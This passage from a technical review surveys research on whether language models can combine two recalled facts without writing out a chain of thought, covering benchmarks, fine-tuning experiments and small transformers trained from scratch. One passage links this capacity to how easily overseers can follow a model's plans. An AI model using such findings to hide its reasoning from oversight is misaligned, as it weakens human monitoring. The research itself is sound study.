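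Another of his experiments separates the difficulty of recalling facts from the difficulty of using one fact to look up another. He asked models to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. Neither lookup depends on the other, so a network can do them in parallel. Opus 4.5 got 85.7 per cent of the sums right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 per cent. He then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which requires another lookup that can't begin until the sum is ready. Accuracy fell to 7.3 per cent for Opus 4.5 and 36.0 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

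Greenblatt left atomic numbers out of the harder set of sums, so the two sets weren't quite the same, but the drop is large enough that the dependent step is probably the main obstacle. The result is also relevant to Leo Gao's January 2023 prediction that future language models would still struggle to compose facts without a chain of thought. Gao's harder test question asks for the element whose atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube, which is 82, or lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80 per cent of the time with filler and 20 per cent without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed on all 128 attempts.

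Open models show a similar advance. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, with 200 chains of each length. They switched off the models' reasoning and kept a chain only if the model could answer every single-hop question in it. On two-hop chains recalled from memory, recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models scored between 37 and 64 per cent. On chains of four or more hops, none scored above 12 per cent.

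These figures are several times those in SOCRATES, but the filter behind them is weaker. Detkov and colleagues removed a chain if the database directly linked two entities that weren't adjacent in the chain, or if a later entity appeared in the name of an earlier one. They didn't check which names appear together in text. One of their examples is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" Any biography of Steven Spielberg is likely to contain both the film and the answer, 1946, so SOCRATES would have excluded a question like that. The higher scores could come from better models, shortcuts or an easier mix of relations, and the results don't show which.

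### Whether the filter removes the best-known facts

One objection to strict filtering is that low scores might reflect a poor grasp of the facts rather than an inability to combine them. Famous people appear in more documents, so their names are more likely to appear with any given answer. Removing every question whose head and answer entities ever appear together therefore tends to remove questions about famous people and keep those about obscure people, about whom a model knows less.

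A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the answer entity appears in a fraction q of all documents, independently of the head entity, which appears in m documents. The chance that the two never appear together is

(1 − q)^m

If the answer appears in one document in a thousand, a person mentioned in 100 documents has a 90 per cent chance of passing the filter. The chance falls to 37 per cent with 1,000 documents and below 0.01 per cent with 10,000. Real names aren't distributed randomly across documents, but being mentioned in more of them almost certainly still lowers the chance of passing. In a search of billions of documents, only fairly obscure head entities or fairly rare answers can pass.

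Latent composability partly avoids this problem because it counts only questions for which the model knows both facts. GPT-4o scored 92.8 per cent with a chain of thought, which confirms that it could retrieve them. But being able to recall each fact when asked directly may not be enough for latent composition, which also needs a copy of the second fact in a later layer than the first. Training plausibly stores often-repeated facts in more places. If so, well-known facts are easier to combine, and those are the facts the filter has removed.

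When Greenblatt restricted his two-hop questions to facts he expected models to know especially well, Opus 4's score with filler rose from 31 to 52 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 per cent, which he suspects is because Gemini easily recalls even little-known award winners. The restricted set kept only questions whose answer is an element or a US state, and those may be easier for reasons other than how well models know the facts.

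The country results in SOCRATES count against the objection. Those questions passed the same search for co-occurring names, and the best models still answered over 80 per cent of them, so the filter alone doesn't make composition impossible. It may still contribute to the low score on years if it leaves people whose nationality models recall reliably but whose birth year they barely recall.

The objection also affects how to interpret the threefold increase that Yang and colleagues found when shortcuts were left in. Questions whose head and answer entities appear together in the training text offer a shortcut, but they also tend to involve better-known facts, so some of the extra correct answers may be real compositions that the filter discards. Separating the two effects would require comparing questions whose single facts are equally common in the training text, but only some of which have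 head and answer entities that appear together there. On present evidence, filtered scores are best read as a cautious estimate, probably too low for well-known facts, and unfiltered scores as too high.

### When the facts are in the prompt

If models fail because they can't retrieve a second fact partway through the layers, they should do much better when the prompt supplies both facts, and large recent models do. Detkov and colleagues put their Wikidata chains in the prompt as text, replaced every entity's name with an invented one so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. The same three models that had scored 37 to 64 per cent from memory now answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of the three-hop questions correctly.

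The advantage shrinks as chains get longer. Kimi correctly answered 81 per cent of four-hop chains, 58 per cent of five-hop chains and 29 per cent of six-hop chains, while DeepSeek was no better than chance by five hops and Nemotron by six. When the prompt gave the facts under their real names, so that models could use both the prompt and their memory, scores on six-hop chains rose to between 36 and 71 per cent. Part of that rise may come from shortcuts, which real names make possible again.

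Greenblatt ran a similar check with Claude Opus 4.5. He put complete tables in the prompt, such as every relevant Nobel Prize winner by year, so that each hop only required matching one entry to another. When he repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 per cent of four-hop questions. The same model did poorly when it had to recall comparable facts, which suggests that the weak point is retrieving facts from the weights mid-computation.

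Small models can fail at two-hop questions even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on a deliberately simple task of seven short sentences. Three give birth years, three state that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last is a question about a birth year that the model can find only by following one of those links. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 per cent. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 per cent, and lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. No other model in the comparison did reliably better than guessing, and different wordings didn't help.

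Large models have not solved every form of the task. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of the edges in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given start. The models named a direct neighbour correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Each point has about three neighbours on average, so a random choice would be right roughly one time in seven, and the weakest models did no better. Twelve other models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

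In this task, the model must follow two links and exclude any point that is also a direct neighbour of the start. Every point along the way branches, whereas the Wikidata chains have one right entity at each step. Models that reliably follow a single chain can therefore still fail when a question of the same nominal depth requires them to track several candidates.

### The trend with scale

Model size made no difference to GPT-3's compositionality gap. Newer evidence suggests that latent composition has improved since then, but much more slowly than written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures something broader than two-hop recall. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Without a chain of thought, the time horizon doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending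 on the subject. An earlier estimate of the doubling time for software tasks, with written reasoning allowed, was 182 days.

According to Redwood Research, the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning rather than from doing more in a single forward pass. It projects almost 10 minutes of latent reasoning in 2030, even at the slow end of a wide range of uncertainty. Some of the benchmarks include factual questions, where memory could account for part of the scores. Human times are another source of error in work of this kind. *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*, a related study of easy maths problems, uses Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical competition entrant would take.

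Results for the newest systems are still informal. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* describes tests of OpenAI's current flagship model. Its author told the model not to use reasoning tokens, checked in the returned data that it hadn't, and judged it "a big step up" on multi-hop questions. The author made up many of the questions, so the model can't have seen those, but a stored link between two of the names could still have helped.

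The post proposes that Astra benefits from looping, which would let it find a bridge entity late in one pass through the layers and use it on the next pass to look up a fact stored in an early layer. The first fact would then no longer have to be stored in an earlier layer than the second, and the network would not have to be much deeper. Scores from standard transformers would also be a poor guide to what such a model can do.

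## Teaching models invented facts and testing whether they combine them

Researchers can't be sure what a model's training data contains about real people, even if they filter their questions carefully. They can avoid this problem by making up the facts. Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. No training text connects Russ with Showing, so the model can't have a stored link between the two names or a memorised answer to the question of where Russ's spouse was born. It might occasionally guess right, but if it beats chance over hundreds of such questions, it must be combining the facts.

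### Two invented facts

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, the first version of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran this test by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new text. They invented 693 chains of the form "the spouse of e₁ is e₂, and e₂ was born in e₃", and presented them as facts about characters in a fictional saga. They gave the people and cities odd names like Hay and Showing so that each name would be a single token for Llama 3.

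For 450 of the chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with a chain of thought. These examples could teach the model to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the data contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each question and answer came in 30 wordings, for a total of 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

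The different wordings matter because a model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* found that models could memorise invented biographies almost perfectly and still score close to zero on questions about people not covered by the fine-tuning questions, even after seeing each person 1,350 times. Varying the wording of the biographies during pretraining (the original, large-scale training) improved the answers.

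Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could usually answer the held-back questions with a chain of thought, but they scored at chance when they had to answer directly. Removing the chain-of-thought examples, or all two-hop examples, from Llama's training data made its written reasoning worse, and its direct answers stayed at chance.

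Accuracy could miss a faint ability to combine facts, so the researchers also measured the loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the right answer a probability of p. A model that spread its probability evenly over 243 cities would have a loss of ln 243, or about 5.5. Real models spread it unevenly, so a model could double the probability of the right city and still give another city a higher probability. Its accuracy would stay the same, but its loss would fall by ln 2, or about 0.7. The researchers couldn't calculate the loss for the OpenAI models. In Llama and Qwen, the loss on the right answers was nearly identical to the loss on answers taken at random from other questions, so this test found no sign that those models had learned anything about where Russ's spouse was born.

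### Two attempts to force the models to compose

One possible reason for the failure is that fine-tuning stored the facts in the wrong order across the layers, though this alone should leave about half of the questions answerable. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training Llama in stages. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first-hop facts, then only layers 12 to 24 on the second-hop facts, and finally all layers on the two-hop questions. They ran this sequence twice to make later training less likely to erase earlier learning. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

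They also tried rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity. Ordinary training rewards a right answer however the model reaches it, so they added a second term to the loss:

L = L(language model) + c · L(bridge)

The researchers tested two versions of the new term separately. One is small when the hidden state after layer 10, at the end of the words that describe the bridge entity, predicts that entity's name. The other is small when that hidden state resembles the model's input vector for the name. In both versions, the term fell to zero on the training questions but stayed close to its chance level on new ones. The model had apparently memorised which name to produce for each training question without learning to look up names in general. The researchers acknowledge that the term rewards only the first hop and does not encourage the model to use the bridge entity after finding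 it.

Similar supervision can work in other designs. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports a method that comes close to chain-of-thought accuracy on two-hop questions when the fine-tuning data includes the facts. Its accuracy was more than 20 per cent higher than that of other methods that don't write out their reasoning. But the method changes how the model computes its answer, so this doesn't show that an ordinary forward pass could learn to do the same.

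### Facts that appear together

Llama did start to answer directly when each training document contained both facts. In this version, the model was trained to reply to "Tell me about Russ" with "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." The rest of the experiment was unchanged.

This success may come from a shortcut created by the fine-tuning. A language model learns by predicting each token from all the earlier ones, and when the facts are in the same document, "Russ" comes before "Showing". Training can therefore link Russ directly to Showing, without going through Hay. When the facts are in separate documents, "Russ" helps to predict only "Hay". Balesni and colleagues offer much the same explanation but still describe the result as latent reasoning.

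They also put other text between the two facts. Sentences about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, though the loss stayed slightly better than chance. A direct link between first name and city would produce this pattern, because in a document about eleven couples each first name comes before eleven cities, which weakens its link to the right one. But a model that combined the facts might also learn less from such documents, so the pattern doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

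Llama could also answer some questions directly, without fine-tuning, when the prompt contained the facts. The prompt listed facts about eleven couples in random order. A stored link can't explain this result, because the model had never seen these people together. The task is easier, however, because the model doesn't need to retrieve either fact from its weights. Small models can lack even this ability, and none of the hybrid architectures tried in *Physics of Language Models* made it reliable.

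### One invented fact and one real one

For the 2025 revision of their paper, Balesni and colleagues added an experiment in which only the first fact was invented. They wrote 17 small datasets, each with about 20 facts that connect fictional people to real things. One fact is that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one dataset at a time, then asked it questions such as when Nadia's favourite programming language was released, or who created it. To name the creator, Martin Odersky, the model had to combine the new fact about Nadia with its knowledge from pretraining that Odersky created Scala.

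The model answered about 20 per cent of these questions correctly without a chain of thought, averaged over 63 types of question. It could recall more than 99 per cent of the new facts but only about 65 per cent of the real ones. If it could answer a two-hop question only when it could recall the real fact, it answered roughly 31 per cent (20 ÷ 65) of the questions for which it could recall both facts. It did so even though its fine-tuning included no two-hop questions, whereas 450 worked examples had not helped when both facts were invented.

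Llama did not reach its 20 per cent score just by guessing common answers. The researchers compared its loss on the right answers with its loss on the same answers shuffled between questions. A model that had learned only which answers are common would do equally well on both. Llama did clearly better on the right answers, though the gap varied a lot between types of question.

Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts could not produce this result. That is probably right for programming languages, but may be too strong for some other datasets. In one of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. If many of the invented names hinted at the country, a model could answer some questions about a person's country from the name alone. Assigning countries to names at random would remove this possibility.

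### How the conclusion changed

The new experiment overturned the paper's main conclusion. The first version, from November 2024, named the failure after the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. It suggested that models might be fundamentally unable to reason latently in any general way, which would make their plans easier to oversee. Balesni and colleagues also cited nine models' failures on real facts as evidence, and suspected that the successes came from facts that appear together in pretraining text.

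The revision still reports the failures with two invented facts but no longer calls them a curse. It states that models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning, and that nobody yet knows how this ability changes with model size. The tests on real facts now cover 19 models and are now in an appendix, included only as context.

Balesni and colleagues now warn about two kinds of mistake. A spurious success is a right answer that looks like composition but comes from memory or a shortcut, as may have happened when both facts appeared in the same document. A spurious failure results from an artificial experiment and would not occur under the conditions in which models normally learn. Their own first conclusion is an example of the second mistake, because it extended the results of a sound experiment with two invented facts to latent reasoning in general. Those results supported a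 claim only about facts learned in that way.

### How a new fact becomes usable

The half-invented experiment followed a design by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024). In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, they studied how a model can use a new fact to answer a question it was not trained on. They propose that three groups of components must work together. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights, upstream components turn the question into a signal that retrieves the fact, and downstream components convert the retrieved fact into an answer. Suppose a model has just learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is asked what language people in his city speak. Upstream components form a representation of John Doe, informative components supply Tokyo, and downstream components go from Tokyo to Japanese.

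To find these components in OLMo-7b, a model with 32 layers, they compared its weights before and after fine-tuning. For a component C, which is one MLP or attention head at one token position, the informative score is

I(C) = R(old weights, with the new weights in C alone) − R(old weights)

where R is the log of the probability that the model gives the right answer. A high score means that the new weights in C are enough to make the answer more likely. For the downstream score, C keeps its old weights but receives the input it would get in the fine-tuned model. The upstream score measures how much more C's output matters once the later layers have their new weights. Feng and colleagues calculated approximations of all these scores, because making every change separately would take too long.

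They used two sets of 20 facts. In the first set, the new fact came first in the chain, such as the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo. In the second set, it came second. For example, the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. When the new fact came first, the informative components were MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name. When it came second, they were mainly MLPs in the late layers, at the last token of the question. Looking up the two facts in sequence would require this arrangement.

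They then tested the result more directly by freezing some layers so that fine-tuning couldn't change them. The table shows the mean rank of the right answer among 20 options, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 9.5.

| What the model had to answer | No layers frozen | First 24 frozen | Last 8 frozen | All frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact, learned as first hop | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.20 |
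| Two-hop question using that first hop | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.10 | 9.25 |
| New fact, learned as second hop | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.10 |
| Two-hop question using that second hop | 1.80 | 0.50 | 6.60 | 9.50 |

The model could learn every new fact perfectly in either the first 24 layers or the last eight. But facts stored only in the last eight were nearly useless as first hops, and facts stored only in the first 24 were nearly useless as second hops. Perfect recall of a single fact therefore doesn't show that a model can use it in a chain.

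The table also points to a possible flaw in the staged training of Llama. Balesni and colleagues put the second facts into layers 12 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, as OLMo does. If the two models work alike, the experiment had the facts in the right order but put the second ones in layers that were too early. Its failure is then weaker evidence that the order and location of facts don't matter.

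### Where the connecting machinery comes from

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model acquires these structures when it is trained on an implication of a fact it has already learned. It can lower its loss by memorising the implication, or by learning to extract the earlier fact and derive the implication from it. If the implication comes before the fact in training, the model can only memorise the implication, because it has no stored fact to extract.

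If this is right, the order of training should matter. To test this, the researchers assigned an animal to each of 20 cities and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe "dax" Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. They trained OLMo on dax facts and wug implications about 80 people, taught it new dax facts about 20 others, and checked whether it could work out their animals. It did much better when the original training had presented the facts first, or mixed facts and implications together, than when all the implications came first. It had learned the training statements equally well in every case.

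A second experiment moves the learned structure from one copy of the model to another. Feng and colleagues trained one copy on the dax facts F and then on their implications. They trained another copy on facts F′, in which the same people had different cities, and gave it the change in weights that the first copy had undergone while learning the implications:

W(grafted) = W(F′) + [W(F, then implications) − W(F)]

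The grafted model should name the animal of each person's old city if that change contained only memorised answers, and the animal of the new city if it contained a mapping from cities to animals. The mean rank of the new city's animal improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 in a control where the added change came from learning the implications without the facts. The mean rank of the old city's animal also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the first copy had memorised some answers as well.

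This is some of the best evidence that a model can go through the bridge entity, because no stage of training had connected these people with their new animals. But the evidence is somewhat fragile. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same effects more weakly, and the graft carried over more of their old answers. In some settings, the order of training made little difference. Even in OLMo, a model that saw all the implications first could still work out a few new ones, which the proposed mechanism doesn't explain.

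The results also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At 0.000003, OLMo learned the new facts and could use them in two-hop questions. At 0.00001, it seemed to learn the facts just as well but did much worse on the questions. An experimenter who had tried only the higher rate might have wrongly concluded that OLMo could not combine the facts. Balesni and colleagues used that higher rate to teach Llama two invented facts, and a far lower one in the half-invented experiment. But they say that in preliminary tests, the difference between the two results was not due to the learning rate, the number of training rounds or the use of paraphrases.

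### Whether fine-tuned facts are different

One objection to all these experiments is that fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining. A real fact appears in many contexts over a long period of training, whereas an invented couple like Russ and Hay appears in at most 120 narrow examples. If the facts are stored differently, a failure to combine invented ones reveals little about what models can do with facts learned in pretraining.

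Balesni and colleagues replied that their 30 wordings make a model more likely to learn the fact rather than just the sentence, which would explain why the models could use these facts in a chain of thought. They also noted that the reversal curse affects both pretrained and fine-tuned facts, which suggests that models represent the two similarly. The second argument is not very strong, since two kinds of storage could share one weakness and still differ in others.

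The half-invented experiment is a better reply because it shows that a fact learned in fine-tuning can serve as the first hop. Feng and colleagues' question about the mayor shows that such a fact can also serve as the second hop, at least in OLMo. So the way fine-tuned facts are stored can't make them unusable in general. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* supports this with a different method, copying selected weights from a fine-tuned model into a pretrained one. It identifies two ways in which models retrieve new facts. Sometimes the model adds the information at the tokens of a name, as it does with pretrained facts, and sometimes it recalls the information at the last token. Some facts need both routes, while for others either is enough.

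Pretrained facts also differ in whether a model can use them to infer something new. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls facts "active" if the model can do this and "inert" if it can only recall them. A fact is more likely to be active if a simple linear formula can read it from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. This linear readability predicts generalisation better than recall does, and it remains predictive after accounting for recall, how often the subject appears, and the size of the relation. The study tested statistical guesses rather than two-hop lookups, but if the distinction also holds for two-hop questions, whether a fact is active may matter more than where the model learned it.

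### Why two invented facts may fail together

Each kind of invented fact works when paired with a real one, which makes the total failure of two invented facts harder to understand. Balesni and colleagues call the contrast surprising and leave it unexplained. It helps to set the experiments side by side according to what was invented in each:

| First fact | Bridge entity | Second fact | Result without chain of thought |
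|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Invented (Hay) | Invented | Chance |
| Invented | Real (Scala) | Real | About 20 per cent correct |
| Invented | Real (Tokyo) | Real | Mean rank 0.00 |
| Real | Real (Tokyo) | Invented | Mean rank 1.80 |
| Invented | Real (Tokyo) | Invented, and learned only through two-hop examples | Better than chance |

In the last row, the experiment with animals, the model could combine two invented links, so the failure in the first row can't be due simply to both facts being new.

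Extractive structures explain much of this pattern. Pretraining text contains many implications of facts about Tokyo and Scala, so a model probably already has components that can use those entities partway through a forward pass. It has no such components for the saga character Hay, who first appeared in fine-tuning. Training on the 450 worked examples can't create them, because each chain has its own bridge entity and Hay isn't in any of those examples. In the animal experiment, by contrast, the same 20 cities appeared in both the worked examples and the test.

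The explanation doesn't account for Llama's failure on most of the half-invented questions, including many for which it must have known both facts. It also leaves open whether a model needs practice in using the particular second fact as a second hop, or only a bridge entity that it already knows well. Johnston and colleagues favour something like the first possibility, since they found that generalisation, as well as storage, fits the idea that a transformer has to learn each fact twice. The question about the mayor supports the second possibility, because OLMo had never practised using the new mayors in a two-hop question.

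One could separate these possibilities by separately teaching a model two invented facts about a real bridge entity. For example, it could learn that Grace Miller lives in Tokyo and that the mayor of Tokyo is Ethan Parker, then be asked to name the mayor of Grace's city. Success would suggest that Hay's novelty was the problem. Neither group reports this test.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on an artificial text and tested them on questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example, as with Hay. A standard transformer, a looped transformer and a variant called DiscoLoop each answered almost none of these questions. Zhang and Chen also designed a looped model, Baton, which passes the bridge entity to the second loop in the form it would have as an input token. Two of Baton's three versions answered almost perfectly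 when trained to predict only the answer. This fits Balesni and colleagues' guess that a model can't easily use a name it has just produced inside the network as the starting point for another lookup.

But real language models learn to predict every token, and when Baton was trained this way, its accuracy on these questions rose and then declined. Removing the parts of the training signal that depended on the particular training set raised peak accuracy but didn't prevent the decline. After the decline, the model could still recall both facts but had lost the ability to carry out the second hop.

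## Training transformers from scratch to see when composition appears

Fine-tuning experiments start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. When such a model fails, a researcher can't easily tell whether the cause is the new facts or something the model learned earlier. Training a transformer from random weights avoids this problem because the researcher chooses every fact and every worked example. The researcher can also inspect the network at any stage of training. But the models in these experiments are tiny, and their training data looks nothing like ordinary text.

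### Composition long after memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all arbitrary symbols. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, for a total of 40,000 single facts. A two-hop question is three tokens, a head entity followed by two relations. With real names, one question would read "Imagine, performer, spouse", and the model would have to predict "Yoko Ono" as the next token. Because the links are random, the wording gives no clue to the answer.

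The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type on single facts and two-hop examples, but held 5 per cent of the single facts back from all the two-hop examples. They then tested it on two kinds of question. Some combined two facts that had each appeared in two-hop examples, but never together. Others combined two held-back facts, which the model had seen only on their own.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99 per cent of its training examples correctly, but it had never scored above 9.2 per cent on new combinations. Wang and colleagues kept training it on the same examples, and its accuracy on new combinations rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 50 times as many steps as it had needed to memorise the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It did not occur for pairs of held-back facts, where accuracy was still zero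 after 2 million steps.

The length of the delay depended on the ratio of two-hop training examples to single facts, not counting held-back facts. The run above had a ratio of 7.2. Each fact leads on to 20 others, about 19 of which are not held back, so the highest possible ratio is about 19. At 7.2, the model saw 38 per cent of the available combinations. At a ratio of 18, it scored 96.7 per cent on new combinations before it had finished memorising its training data, though it was seeing about 95 per cent of all combinations. Changing the number of entities while keeping the ratio at 9 barely changed how far generalisation lagged behind memorisation. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data matters more than the amount.

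Real text may have a much lower ratio. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci estimated it at about 0.5 for the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-hop questions (cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*). They added facts until the ratio reached 6.25, and their model could then answer questions about new combinations of facts. The ratio across a large model's whole training text is harder to estimate, but is probably higher for famous people than for obscure ones.

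### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues examined the network at many points during training, using the logit lens to read its hidden states and patching to test which ones affected the answer. After grokking, the network makes two lookups in turn. In the example, the lower five layers retrieve Lennon at the token "performer", while the network keeps "spouse" at that word's own position. The upper three layers combine Lennon with "spouse" to retrieve Ono.

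To measure how much the answer depended on the bridge entity, the researchers reran each question with a different relation in place of "performer". They copied the layer 5 hidden state from this run into the original run and counted how often the answer changed. Swapping in this hidden state had very little effect just after the model had memorised its training data, but the effect grew strongly during grokking.

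The bridge entity, however, was readable at that position from the start of grokking. Someone using only the logit lens would have found Lennon there and might have concluded that the model was composing two facts, when it was mostly recalling memorised answers. At this stage, the lower layers already retrieved the bridge entity, but the upper layers had not yet learned to use it.

Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising everything takes 313,600 entries, of which 40,000 are single facts and 273,600 are two-hop examples. Composing takes at most 80,000, with one copy of each fact in the lower layers and one in the upper. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that store less. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner, as this explanation predicts.

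The same researchers found that a model can use held-back facts when the two lookups don't depend on each other. They taught a model the ages of invented people and asked it to compare two people's ages. After grokking, the model could compare people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison. It looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. This fits Greenblatt's finding that large commercial models add two recalled numbers far more reliably than they use the sum for another lookup.

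### Why only the second fact matters

Wang and colleagues explain the failure on held-back facts by arguing that training doesn't lead the model to store a copy of a fact in its upper layers unless the fact is the second hop in some training example. This implies that a held-back fact should still work as a first hop, because the lower layers store every fact. Their test couldn't check this because both facts in each question were held back.

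*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separates the two positions. The study used the same kind of data, with 2,000 held-back facts, a ratio of 7.2 and an eight-layer model, but had four test sets instead of two:

| First fact used in two-hop training | Second fact used in two-hop training | Second fact usable in the upper layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Near 100% |
| No | Yes | Yes | Over 80% |
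| Yes | No | No | Near 0% |
| No | No | No | Near 0% |

The result depends almost entirely on the second fact. Training on a fact by itself is enough to make it usable as a first hop, though the scores in the second row rose later than those in the first. A fact becomes usable as a second hop only if it has already been a second hop in training. On average, each fact that the researchers did not hold back was the second hop in about seven training examples.

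Neither missing facts nor failure to find the bridge entity caused the problem in the bottom two rows. The model could answer every single-fact question, and Wang and colleagues had already confirmed that their model represented the right bridge entity at layer 5 even when it got questions about held-back facts wrong.

### When an output has to serve as an input

When a model learns that Lennon's wife is Ono, it starts from the input vector for the token "Lennon", at the bottom of the network. In a two-hop question, Lennon first appears in the middle of the network, as the answer to another lookup. Training on single facts doesn't require the network to represent him the same way in both places. So the upper layers may be able to turn an internal "Lennon" into the output "Lennon" without being able to look up anything about him.

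Balesni and colleagues had already suggested a version of this idea, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives more direct evidence for it.

The researchers first tested whether the model represents a bridge entity in the same way when different facts lead to it. In the example, this means taking the hidden state for Lennon produced by "the father of Julian Lennon" and putting it into the question about the performer of "Imagine", at layer 5. If the two states are interchangeable, the answer should still be Yoko Ono. Early in training, this replacement usually failed. States from ordinary facts started to work as accuracy rose on new combinations (the first row of the table), and states from held-back facts started to work later, as accuracy rose in the second row. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using the original state.

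This explains why held-back facts can serve as the first hop. Once the state they produce for Lennon resembles the one ordinary facts produce, the upper layers can use either. The evidence rests partly on two curves rising together, which could be because they share a cause. It also doesn't explain why held-back facts fail as the second hop.

The researchers compared what the upper layers do with single facts and with two-hop questions. They tried to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 using a single matrix multiplication. For single facts the prediction was nearly perfect, which suggests that the answer was already present at layer 5 and the upper layers only converted it into an output. For two-hop questions the prediction was much less accurate.

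They then blocked attention in three layers at a time. Blocking the upper three hardly affected accuracy on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Blocking lower layers had the opposite effect. So in this model, training on a single fact hardly trains the upper layers to look that fact up.

In the most convincing test, the researchers collected the layer-5 states that represented each entity and relation, fed them directly into layer 6, and trained the upper layers to produce the right answers for the held-back facts. The model saw no two-hop examples that used those facts. Its accuracy rose substantially on both question types it had previously failed, after only 7,750 extra steps, compared with 3.5 million in the original training.

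This doesn't show whether the upper layers had lacked a copy of the fact or the ability to accept the bridge entity in its mid-network form, because the extra training supplied both. Another of their experiments helps to distinguish the two. It alternated the usual training with training the upper four layers on single facts presented as ordinary input vectors. This gave those layers their own copies of the held-back facts, but in a form suited to inputs. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when only the second fact was held back.

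The researchers infer that the usual training then pulled the bridge entity's hidden state towards its input vector, so the upper layers could use it. However, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to about 6 per cent when only the first fact was held back, and to about 4 per cent when both were. A copy in the upper layers is therefore not enough unless the lower layers deliver the bridge entity in a matching form.

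### Using the same layers twice

A looped transformer avoids both requirements because it needs only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues had tried this on a small scale by giving the top four layers of their model the same weights as the bottom four. The model then began to answer questions about pairs of held-back facts, although it learned these much more slowly than ordinary new combinations.

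*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* studied this design in more detail. Because the same weights process both passes, training pushes the bridge entity's representation towards the form it would have as an input. The researchers compared the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with the state at layer 1 when the same entity was an ordinary input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.81 in the looped model and almost exactly 0 in the standard one.

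They also tested looped models on real facts from Wikidata. They chose the 100 best-connected people and everything linked to them, because most of the database has too few two-hop paths per fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for looped models of two designs:

| Facts used in two-hop training | GPT-style, symbols | Llama-style, symbols | GPT-style, Wikidata | Llama-style, Wikidata |
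|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Second only | 97 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| First only | 97 | 83 | 79 | 74 |
| Neither | 84 | 54 | 66 | 62 |

The improvement in the bottom two rows is large, since a standard model scored near zero there on symbols. The exact figures are less certain, because an appendix gives different ones for the looped model, about 80 per cent when only the second fact had appeared in two-hop training and 60 per cent when neither had. Deeper looped models did better on the hard questions, so the two sets may come from models of different sizes. Guessing could also explain some of the correct answers on Wikidata, because one answer could account for up to 20 per cent of the examples for a given pair of relations.

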